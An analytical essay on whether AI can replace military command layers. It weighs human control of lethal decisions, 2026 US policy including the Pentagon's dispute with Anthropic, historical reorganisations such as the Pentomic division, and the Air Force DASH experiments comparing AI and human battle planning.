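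The aftermath of a naval accident suggests that this is harder in practice. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy blamed the crew, charging the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Federal safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to the news outlet ProPublica, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone", because the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame.

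Keeping a human at the point of decision guarantees that there will be someone to blame, but not that the right person will be blamed. Additional layers of command do not obviously help, because when four officers have each signed an order, each can claim to have relied on the others. A single approving officer may make responsibility clearer.

### Owning the decision

Soldiers who risk their lives on an order, and citizens in whose name they kill, have an interest in knowing who gave the order and why. A commander can explain the decision to both groups and resign over it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person had enough time to deliberate.

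The usual phrase "human in the loop" falls well short of Asaro's demanding standard. DiNapoli objects that it sets no minimum quality for the human's contribution. His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that automatically tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator has to authorise the shot, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button. Most people would accept that when a rocket is about to land on a base. But the phrase would equally cover a commander who did no more than press a button when choosing which village to shell.

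This argument requires that one person be responsible for the decision and have time to think about it. It gives some support for keeping intermediate commanders, because soldiers may find it easier to trust a colonel they have met than a general who directs dozens of units. Finding out how much difference that makes would require surveys rather than philosophical argument.

### Approvals reserved for higher commanders

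Although one competent human would satisfy most of these arguments, armed forces often require more than one. Their rules of engagement, the orders governing when and against whom a force may use weapons, typically let junior commanders approve ordinary strikes and reserve riskier ones for their superiors. A strike may be riskier because of the number of civilians likely to die, the kind of target, or the political consequences. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an air strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, according to Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon.

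In an invented example, the 16 battalions of a simplified division propose 160 strikes a day. Battalion commanders may approve 120 of them, the four brigade commanders decide another 32, and the division commander decides the riskiest eight. If each decision above battalion level takes 15 minutes, each brigade commander and the division commander spend two hours a day on them. If the brigades were removed, someone else would have to make their 32 decisions.

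If the 32 strikes go up to the general, she would have 40 decisions a day, which would take ten hours. To stay within two hours, she would have to make each one in three minutes. The 32 strikes would still get a second review, but a hasty one, and the brigade would no longer review the riskiest eight.

If the approvals move down to the battalions instead, hardly anyone's workload grows, because the battalions already examined these proposals before forwarding them. But the proposals lose their second review. In the earlier example of independent reviewers, that loss raises the share of bad proposals that get through from 4% to 20%.

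An army could avoid both outcomes by placing four colonels in the division headquarters and delegating the 32 approvals to them. But these colonels would not command the battalions and would probably know less about the ground. The army would also have to keep four senior posts it may have hoped to cut.

Software complicates every version because the estimate of civilian deaths determines whose approval a strike needs. If a program estimates two deaths when the true number is twelve, the proposal may never reach the senior officer whose job was to question it. A force that automates this estimate therefore lets software determine who makes the decision, even if a person approves every strike.

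### Is the last human the wrong safeguard?

Santoro objects that people who can override a machine at the last moment are the least reliable protection against its errors. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van may hold explosives or somebody's shopping, and they have to judge from its movements, the time of day and how far its behaviour departs from local habits. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. He responds similarly to the claim that combat is too novel for any training data, arguing that a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive data will probably defeat one hurried operator too.

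Any method of choosing targets will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes strike a civilian van, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro wants governments and commanders to decide beforehand how to balance the two, in line with doctrine, law and the rules of engagement, and engineers to build that balance into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing and would no longer question individual strikes.

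Much of Santoro's case is persuasive where an operator has seconds to act and sees only what the machine sees, and experiments do show people missing machine errors. But the case depends on that condition. A soldier who watches children climb out of the van has information that the model may lack. The enemy also adapts, and within months may be faking a cue that used to be reliable. Proportionality depends on the military advantage of each strike at the time it is made, which designers cannot know in advance.

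Monitoring for systemic failure also allows some harm before it detects a fault. Suppose a system normally picks the wrong target in 2% of strikes and a fault raises that to 6%. Over 50 strikes, the healthy system would make one error on average and the faulty one three, but the healthy system would still make three or more about 8% of the time by chance. By the time a monitor could be fairly confident there was a fault, the faulty system would have hit several wrong targets, even if somebody promptly checked what each strike hit.

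Control at the design stage would also give engineers and ministry officials some of the authority that commanders hold now. Removing command layers would matter less, because a brigade commander has no part in calibrating a targeting model months before a war. The approach suits decisions that recur thousands of times and have measurable errors. It does not suit a one-off decision, such as whether to cross a river at dawn, because nobody can calibrate an error rate for it.

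In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue against human control on different grounds. The usual case for pairing people with AI, as they summarise it, is that each has valuable abilities the other lacks, so the pair has more abilities than either alone and will outperform both. They reply that the conclusion can fail even if all the premises are true, because adding a slow part to a fast system can damage it.

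Hill and Gerras expect a backlog first. If software proposes 30 targets an hour and an officer can properly judge only 20, 30 proposals are waiting after three hours. The officer could approve them in bundles, accept the machine's advice without scrutiny, or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach her. If she approves in bundles, she moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", though everyone still describes her as in the loop. Changing the settings may unbalance other parts of the system that depend on her timing. Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces will probably end up with AI that can make lethal decisions alone. They add that an AI designed to limit human harm might choose more compassionately than a person who relies on AI advice.

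Their argument draws on analogy, psychology and a few reported cases, without a measured comparison of the two arrangements. It also concerns high-intensity war, and they accept that people assisted by AI will probably do well in some other settings. A commander can sometimes slow the stream of decisions by capping the number of strikes, at least when attacking. A compassionate machine would also not provide a person to hold accountable. But if the backlog is as serious as they fear, armies that want human authority have a reason to be careful about removing layers, since fewer commanders would then face the same stream of decisions.

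### Designing for human authority

Several writers accept that a person's mere presence offers little protection and try to specify what would offer more. DiNapoli proposes that human control of a system is meaningful if a person can understand and shape its outcomes. He compares four earlier definitions from campaigners, a think tank and the Red Cross. Three of them also require that someone can intervene once an attack is under way. DiNapoli drops that condition because many states already use defensive weapons that are too fast for anyone to intervene, and he counts design, testing and training as forms of control. His definition is flexible, but it leaves open how much understanding is enough, so it does not settle whether a general who approves 40 strikes at three minutes each has meaningful control.

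In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) want officers to be able to reject a recommendation without disrupting the rest of the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. The system should automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review, and no output should trigger force by itself. State-owned software would sit between the commercial model and the commander, check each recommendation against policy, and keep a log so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

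Unlike "human in the loop", these properties are specific enough for an officer to test a real product against them. Sending difficult cases upwards also requires a higher level with time to look at them, so it conflicts with a reform that leaves one overworked general at the top. However, a right to contest advice will achieve little if officers have only 20 seconds to use it. Wei and Shu also present no experiment and keep their system's internal methods secret.

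Hepworth and colleagues think the vocabulary of control is becoming outdated. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander directs capable machines somewhat as she directs subordinates under mission command. She states her intent, assigns roles, sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk, and monitors progress. For example, she might tell a group of drones to keep a road closed until dark without firing near the clinic, and let them choose the patrol pattern.

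Like mission command among people, the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues would suit a shorter chain of command, but trusting machines differs from trusting human subordinates. Mission command relies on mutual trust between people who share an understanding of the mission, and a captain who misuses her freedom can lose her command. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. Their proposal protects human authority best when the commander knows where the machines are likely to misinterpret her intent, which she has to learn by training with them.

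### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in January 2023 and does not appear to have revised since. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force", which is compatible with a weapon that selects its own targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called in July for updated definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

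The directive's more important limit for command layers is that it covers only weapon systems. DiNapoli describes three tools that the US Army tested in 2020. TITAN combines data from many sources, Prometheus finds threats in the data and produces coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches each target with a weapon. Together they do much of a targeting staff's work, but the directive does not govern them because they are not weapons. Most such tools also fall outside the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons. An army could therefore replace most of a brigade's targeting staff with software without coming under the directive, the best-known American rule on military autonomy.

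Policy in 2026 has favoured speed. In January, as part of the Pentagon's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Under that wording, the supplier no longer sets limits on use. The limits come from the law and from the Pentagon's own policies, which a secretary can change. In June, President Donald Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials now have deadlines for working out the details, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous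 Warfare Command*. The plan would add a headquarters, whether or not AI later reduces the number of existing ones.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. A White House framework of October 2024 forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the protection to some of the staff work before the decision. But a later president can withdraw the framework. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American nuclear chain of command is already very short, since the president alone can order a launch. Human authority can evidently coexist with few layers of command, although critics have long worried about leaving such a decision to one person.

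Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Their expert group has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States repeatedly rejected. Hepworth and colleagues report that the group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording is easier to agree on because each state can decide what its context requires. Like the American directive, these talks concern weapons, so they offer little guidance on software that plans operations or replaces a staff.

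China announced its support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but defined them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues consider technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict them. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, has argued that AI should not replace commanders, a position close to that of the officers in Dubai. But generals are not bound by what a newspaper argues, and an army could keep human commanders while reducing their number.

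### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of who may set limits on military use of AI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he designated it a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

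The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a model shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision, which was made under a different law.

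Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

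## Armies that removed or restored a command layer

Several armies have abolished a command layer, and some later restored it. Outsiders can treat these reorganisations as natural experiments by comparing each army before and after the change. None of these armies had software that could do a headquarters' planning, but some of the people who designed the reorganisations expected newer technology, such as radios or computer networks, to let each commander direct more units. Officers now expect the same of AI.

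### The division without brigades

The US Army has successfully removed a command layer at least once. In the First World War its divisions had about 28,000 people, with the infantry in two brigades of two regiments each. In the 1930s the Army replaced horses with motor vehicles, and from 1937 to 1939 it tested a smaller division. According to *Evolution and Endurance*, a RAND history (Kedzior 2000), the new division had no brigades, so its three infantry regiments answered directly to the division commander. The Army fought the Second World War and the Korean War with this structure and changed it little until 1956.

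The Army could remove the brigades easily because each had directed only two regiments. It also dropped one of the four regiments, so the division commander had three infantry subordinates instead of two. Career interests had helped preserve the brigades until then. In 1920 a committee preferred to keep them, partly because a three-regiment division would have eliminated posts for brigadier generals.

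In 1943 the Army also removed the regiments from most of its armoured divisions. Small headquarters called combat commands then directed whatever mix of tank, infantry and artillery battalions the division commander gave them.

### The Pentomic division

The Army's next attempt went badly. *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020) reports that the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, announced a new infantry division in October 1956. The official reason was that a concentrated force would be an easy target in a nuclear war. Money was also a reason. President Dwight Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear weapons, which mostly belonged to the Air Force, and Kedzior reports that the Army's budget fell from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion in 1961. Taylor wanted to show that the Army still had a role.

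The old division had three regiments, each with three battalions, and the battalions commanded the companies. The Pentomic division had five "battle groups", each directly commanding four rifle companies, later five. The Army in effect merged the regiment and the battalion into one layer. If a nuclear bomb destroyed one battle group, the other four could fight on. Tests in 1954 had suggested that better communications would let a division commander control five units instead of three.

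Terpeluk (1995), in *Lessons from the Past and a Vision of the Future*, compares the old regiment with the first version of the battle group:

| | Regiment | Battle group |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a division | 3 | 5 |
| People | 3,520 | 1,427 |
| Soldiers in rifle squads | 729 | 528 |
| Mortars | 57 | 21 |
| Front it was expected to hold | 5,000 yards | 5,000 yards |

On paper, the Army had turned headquarters and support posts into infantry posts. The whole division shrank by 21%, from 17,459 people to 13,748, but the number of soldiers in its rifle squads rose by 21%, from 2,187 to 2,640.

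The regiments' support work still had to be done. Each regiment had had a service company to bring up its supplies, but a battle group had only one supply and maintenance platoon, whose single truck squad also supported the kitchens. Terpeluk writes that the Army never filled this gap, and that infantry units had to lend soldiers to the overwhelmed supply units. Some of the extra riflemen were therefore doing supply work. The division also had only enough armoured carriers and large trucks to move one battle group at a time, so most of a force that was supposed to scatter and regroup quickly would have had to walk.

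*The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986) describes a related problem in defence. The Army planned to place its units on "islands of resistance" three to five miles apart and accepted that the enemy would get between them. One general proposed supplying the islands by air, but an airborne division had 37 helicopters, all with limited range and capacity, and the other divisions had fewer.

Commanders also had too many units to control. A division commander had about 16 subordinate units, including five battle groups as well as artillery, tank, engineer, reconnaissance and supply units. The colonel of a battle group had to direct his companies himself, without the battalion commanders who used to do it for him. Colonel David Hackworth recalled in his memoir, quoted by Army Times, that a battle group commander could easily have nine manoeuvre elements, more than most colonels of the day could control.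 The distance between units made control harder still with the radios of the time.

The Army had tested the concept poorly. In a 1955 exercise in Nevada, a tank force waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion and began to advance eight minutes after the blast. The exercise impressed visiting reporters, but the Army's own classified report, which Bacevich quotes, called it "an unrealistic maneuver". Soldiers had spent days positioning the vehicles, and before the blast they could communicate only over specially laid telephone lines. The exercise also left out the more than 100 wheeled vehicles the force needed for supply, repairs and medical evacuation, and supply became one of the division's main weaknesses.

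The Pentomic division never fought a war. General Paul Freeman said that he shuddered whenever he thought of it, and General George Decker, who became chief of staff in 1960, judged it unsuitable for combat. Both said this in interviews in the 1970s, long after the Army had abandoned the design, so hindsight may have made their judgments harsher.

After John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, the Army abandoned the battle groups with what Bacevich calls "almost unseemly haste". It brought back battalions and put three brigade headquarters between them and the division commander, who could move battalions from one brigade to another. By 1964 the Army again had two headquarters between division and company instead of one.

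### Radios or structure?

Terpeluk, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, blamed the earlier failure on 1950s technology. In 1995 he proposed regrouping the 36 tank and infantry companies of a heavy division into four regiments with no battalions. He argued that digital networks would let each colonel direct about eight of these companies, along with two anti-tank companies and a mortar company. People who now want AI to replace headquarters can likewise argue that the technology has improved.

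Suppose the Pentomic division had had perfect radios and a generous budget. The Army could have bought enough trucks, guns and helicopters, so their shortage is weak evidence against removing a layer. The colonel could have reached every company, but he would still have had nine units to think about, and better radios would have brought him more reports from each. The battle groups would still have needed service companies, which would have used up some of the people the Army had saved.

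Lieutenant colonels had also lost the battalion commands they needed for experience, which better radios would not have fixed. General William DePuy later called this flaw "lethal for purely institutional reasons". To address it, Terpeluk gave each of his regiments four lieutenant colonels in senior posts and suggested that majors, rather than captains, command the companies. His plan abolishes the battalion headquarters but keeps much of the experience that went with it, though it requires more senior officers.

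Layman, in *Does the U.S. Army Need Divisions?* (2003), doubts that the Pentomic division failed because of its commander's span of control. He counts eight main subordinates and finds no evidence that this was too many. He thinks the design more likely failed because it was too weak to fight without nuclear weapons. The question is hard to settle because nobody seems to have measured how commanders coped, and the count is eight or 16 depending on whether it includes the support units.

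The armoured divisions provide a rough comparison. They faced the same budget cuts and nuclear threat in those years, with radios of the same generation, but kept three combat commands between the division commander and the battalions. Terpeluk reports that they needed only minor changes, and the design that replaced the Pentomic division gave the infantry a similar structure. Armoured divisions also had far more vehicles, which explains part of the difference. Even so, a structure that kept the layer worked with 1950s equipment.

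John Moore, a former British defence official, has proposed reviving the Pentomic idea because drones now threaten concentrated troops much as nuclear weapons did. In his version, which Army Times described in October 2025, companies spread out in villages and woods and gather into battle groups only to attack. Moore argues that even the smallest unit can now scout and strike precisely with its own drones, and that modern networks make it possible to control scattered units. He says the change would be cheap because it mainly requires a different structure, training and attitude.

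Drones fix one serious weakness of the 1950s plan, because they can watch and attack the gaps between units. They help less with supply. Small drones can carry batteries or medicine to an isolated company, but they usually cannot deliver nearly enough ammunition or water. Michael Peck, who wrote the article, also objects that a scattered force depends on junior leaders who act on their own initiative, and that these leaders die in large numbers. He argues that such losses had made the German army more rigid by 1944, and that they did the same to the Ukrainian army after its early successes in 2022. Software might help an inexperienced lieutenant plan, but the lieutenant would then depend more heavily on it.

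### Thomas White and the division

In June 2001 the Secretary of the Army, Thomas White, suggested removing a higher layer, the division, and expected this to happen in ten to fifteen years. White, who had come from the energy company Enron, said that information technology had flattened private firms by letting everyone easily share the same picture of the situation. Brigades would report to the corps directly or through small mobile command posts, which could easily have become small divisions themselves.

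Layman, then an Army major, tested the idea by counting the combat units a corps commander would control without division headquarters. He took a corps with four divisions, a separate brigade and a cavalry regiment, and assumed that it would keep all its combat units. The commander would have 13 manoeuvre brigades, five aviation brigades, seven artillery brigades and the equivalent of two cavalry regiments, or 27 units in all. Even the much smaller V Corps in Germany would have had 15.

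Layman compares these totals with the two to five divisions that Army doctrine gave a corps. His own evidence shows that this limit is too strict, since VII Corps had at least eight major subordinates in the 1991 Gulf War, but a total of 27 is still more than three times that number. He cites a 1998 study by the Army's behavioural research institute, which concluded that technology might widen spans of control "but at a cost", because staffs would have to maintain more equipment and manage more data.

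The count of 27 is also a worst case, because an army that abolished divisions could rearrange its brigades. John Brinkerhoff, a retired colonel who supported abolishing divisions, proposed corps with 11 combat brigades each. His plan would have reduced the Army's 73 brigades, including reserves, to 62, but it needed nine corps headquarters when the active Army had four. Much of the work of the division headquarters would therefore have moved up to new corps headquarters.

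Divisions had also taken on jobs besides fighting. A division headquarters could command all the Army forces in a small operation, or all the land forces of several countries while a corps ran the wider campaign. Layman doubted that a colonel with a busy brigade staff could take this over, or that allied generals would agree to serve under one. He finished writing as American troops advanced on Baghdad in 2003 and found it "impossible to believe" that brigades could fight such a war directly under a corps. His opinion was informed, but the invasion did not test that arrangement.

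### Modular brigades

The U.S. Army kept the division as a command layer, but from 2004 it moved much of the divisions' artillery, engineers, reconnaissance and supply troops into the brigades. This "modular" reform let a brigade combat team fight with less help from higher headquarters, and let a division headquarters command whichever brigades the Army sent it.

Experience in Iraq offers some support for wider spans of command. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2005) reports that the 1st Cavalry Division had 52 battalions there, more than twice the usual number. The military news site credits better communications and skilled staff officers, who had to reconfigure their equipment to handle all the information. But the division still had brigade headquarters beneath it, so no general directed all 52 battalions alone. Many of the units were also policing separate districts, which makes a wide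 span easier to manage.

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan often gave a battalion extra companies. Hoover based his case for permanently larger battalions partly on interviews with officers who had served there. The interviews show that some officers coped, but the Army could choose which battalions to enlarge and reverse the decision if one struggled. Hoover also acknowledges that two earlier structures with larger units, the Pentomic division and the mechanised battalions of the 1980s, failed.

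The Army has since reversed part of the modular reform because it expects to fight an enemy with comparable weapons. General James Rainey, while he headed Army Futures Command, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the aim was to re-establish the division commander's ability to "wage, shift and sustain the main effort". The artillery, air defence, intelligence and electronic warfare units that colonels had controlled would instead support the whole division. According to Fukuyama and Shulsky, artillery and intelligence are among the functions that tend to shift authority to higher commanders.

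### Russia and China

Russia removed the division from most of its ground forces after its war with Georgia in August 2008. It won quickly, but the fighting exposed poor coordination and old equipment. Many divisions were also nearly empty and could fight only after calling up reservists. The defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, replaced divisions and regiments with brigades that he wanted to keep permanently ready for small wars. Army headquarters, which had sent orders to regiments through divisions, now sent them straight to brigades.

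Russia soon began to restore its divisions, re-establishing two famous ones near Moscow in 2013 and forming several more in the west of the country from 2016. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it announced that it would turn more brigades into divisions. A division is better suited to a long front than a brigade because it can rest one regiment while others hold the line, and it has more artillery to shift between them.

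The reversal does not prove that the brigades failed. In early 2022 Russia fought mostly with battalion tactical groups, temporary units drawn from both brigades and regiments, and many of them were short of infantry. Russia had also planned for Ukraine to collapse within days, and no arrangement of headquarters would have rescued that plan. The Russian army was also growing, so it needed more headquarters of some kind.

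China made a similar change in 2017 and has largely kept it. It cut the number of group armies, roughly equivalent to corps, from 18 to 13 and replaced most of their divisions and regiments with brigades. A typical group army has six combined-arms brigades and six supporting ones, so its commander has about twelve direct subordinates. Some staff work moved down, and battalions that had almost no staff received small ones. Twelve subordinates is far above the traditional limits, and China has not fought a major war with this structure, so its success is as uncertain as the Pentomic division's was in 1960.

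China's leaders can also shorten the chain of command without abolishing any layer of it. In a "skip-echelon" order, a senior military or political leader bypasses the headquarters in between and instructs a lower unit directly. *China's Military May Discard Its Rigid Command Structure*, the National Guard Association of the United States' summary of a RAND report, describes three possible futures for Chinese command. China could adopt mission command fully, allow it only in some units such as special forces and warships, or keep tight central control and skip echelons more often.

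RAND's researchers think full mission command would make Chinese forces harder to paralyse, because units could continue after losing contact with headquarters. Skip-echelon orders would make the forces easier to paralyse, because such orders depend on a senior leader who can see the situation and reach the unit. They also create confusion if nobody tells the commander who was bypassed. For example, a brigade commander may be counting on a reserve battalion that a general has already sent elsewhere. Software could at least notify the brigade commander automatically.

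The three futures are forecasts, and RAND's researchers expect the Communist Party to put its own control first in any case. But China's reforms have shortened its chain of command while keeping authority concentrated at the top, which shows that fewer layers need not mean more freedom for junior commanders.

### Ukraine's corps

Of these cases, Ukraine comes closest to the conditions that supporters of flatter command have in mind. Its officers follow the fighting on shared digital maps and live drone video, and they use some AI to find targets. Ukraine nevertheless began organising its brigades into permanent corps in 2025.

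Until then the brigade had been the largest permanent combat formation in most of the army. Temporary groupings directed whichever brigades were in each sector at the time. Officers complained that the groupings' headquarters did not know the units they commanded and had little reason to preserve them, since somebody else would soon have to deal with the losses. The headquarters also sometimes detached battalions from their own brigades and sent them to fight under commanders they did not know.

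Each new corps is meant to have its own staff and about five brigades that stay with it. The reform replaces a temporary layer with a permanent one, so it does not necessarily lengthen the chain of command. It took time to put into practice because many brigades were fighting far from their new corps. The army had excellent battlefield networks, but after three years of full-scale war it decided that it needed a stronger headquarters above the brigade. A general can see where a brigade is on a shared map, but needs longer to learn how tired it is and how far to trust its commander's reports.

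### Where the work goes

In these cases, the work of an abolished layer tends to pass to extra headquarters above it, extra staff below it, or soldiers taken from other duties. An army that wants AI to replace its brigades could list each job a brigade does and name who or what will do it. Software could schedule the supply trucks, but someone has to drive and protect them. It could also combine the battalions' reports and recommend which battalion should get the artillery, but a commander would still have to settle any dispute.

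There are too few cases, and too much else changed in each, to tell reliably how much of each result came from the missing layer. While the US Army was introducing the Pentomic division, it was also changing its doctrine, losing funding and, as Layman notes, adopting a new rifle, machine gun, tank and armoured carrier. The Army then restored its battalions under a new president with a different strategy, while also receiving more troops and money. Russia brought back divisions while preparing for a larger war.

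AI may also relieve the overload that radios and computer networks made worse. Those technologies gave commanders more information but left their staffs to read it, while current AI can read the reports, summarise them and draft a plan. But the Army's tests in 1954 were also encouraging, and they did not show how a colonel would manage nine scattered units that were running out of supplies.

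## Experiments on how fast and how well machines plan

In April 2025 the US Air Force began comparing how fast software and people plan, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and one military team write tools for air battle managers, the officers and enlisted airmen who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

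The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each sprint in 2025 tested only one of those 13. The crews were doing work that takes minutes, whereas a brigade staff may plan for hours or days.

### Seven times as fast

DASH-1 tested how quickly a crew could work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable when something appeared on the battlefield. A ship drifting towards the coast might call for rescue, resupply or attack, depending on whose it is and what the rules of engagement allow. Four companies and a military team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The crews first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then similar ones with the new tools.

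*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unassisted crews and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said its errors were "on par with human error", but the release gives no error rate for the software or the crews.

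The seven-fold figure is useful because it describes people working with software, which is how armed forces say they will use it. However, every crew did the unassisted run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier later scenarios. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but the Air Force could have ruled it out by having half the crews start with the tools.

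### Ten plans in eight seconds

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools for DASH-2 that chose the best available weapon for a target. One battle manager explained that finding everything a strike needs takes time, because it may require two weapons on two different aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the series, told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold difference, based on 320 seconds per plan for the humans and 0.8 seconds for the software. But a commander waits for a set of options, and the software produced its set 120 times faster (eight seconds against 960).

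Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). By General Claude's numbers, they produced only about three times as many. One airman put the unassisted process at about ten minutes instead of 16. The two officers probably measured different things. General Claude may have described one tool on one problem, and Ohlund an average. The software was clearly much faster, but the Air Force hasn't released enough data to support a figure as precise as "400 times".

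Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a plan can look complete, with an aircraft in range and a suitable warhead, but the weapon may be unable to detect its target. An officer will catch the mistake only if she knows the forecast and how the weapon finds its target. Many of the weapons in DASH-2 belonged to the Army or Navy, and one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

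Days before General Claude spoke, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) had described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The two accounts are compatible, because human crews also write plans that would fail. The release gives no human error rate. It reports that the validity of one tool's recommendations was 70%, and projects that one algorithm adjustment would have raised it to more than 90%.

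Even if machines and people had equal error rates, the machines' output would also take more checking. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, each problem would have 90 bad options, while a human crew that produced three plans with the same error rate would have about one. Nobody will read 300 options, so the software ranks them and people look at the top few. The error rate among those few matters much more than the overall rate, but the Air Force's release doesn't include it.

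Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan. Checking all ten of the software's plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. If she works down the list and stops at the first good plan, and 70% are good, she will check an average of 1.4 plans, which takes just under three minutes. The software then saves most of the planning time, provided she recognises the bad plans and doesn't need the best of the good ones.

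General Claude blamed the mistakes on the short development time and expected later tools to make fewer. He was probably right, since programmers had built these tools in two weeks with the AI of mid-2025. He still wanted a person to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future".

### Why people scored 48%

By the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, the software also appeared to produce better plans than people did. Six companies and a military team built tools that generated whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. These ranged from standard tasks, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel.

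In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the software took less than a minute to produce plans, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one cuts the time by about 95%, so the two figures probably come from different comparisons.

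Half of the trained battle managers' plans were unworkable, probably because the test was unusually hard for them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, spacecraft and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data that the participants knew from work.

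Both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets of weapons data. People often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This advantage matters in war, which also presents staffs with unfamiliar problems and too much to read. But the result doesn't show that software plans better than an experienced staff drawn from several services. On familiar air operations, people would probably have come much closer to the software's performance.

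The 97% is also the score of the best tool, and neither account gives scores for the others. Picking the winner after the test exaggerates how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. The human figure seems to describe typical performance, so it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the averages for both.

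Human work also contributed to the winning score. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" excludes this preparation. In a war, new orders and weapons data would keep arriving, and somebody would have to prepare them or build software that could. A headquarters might need fewer planners but more people to look after its data.

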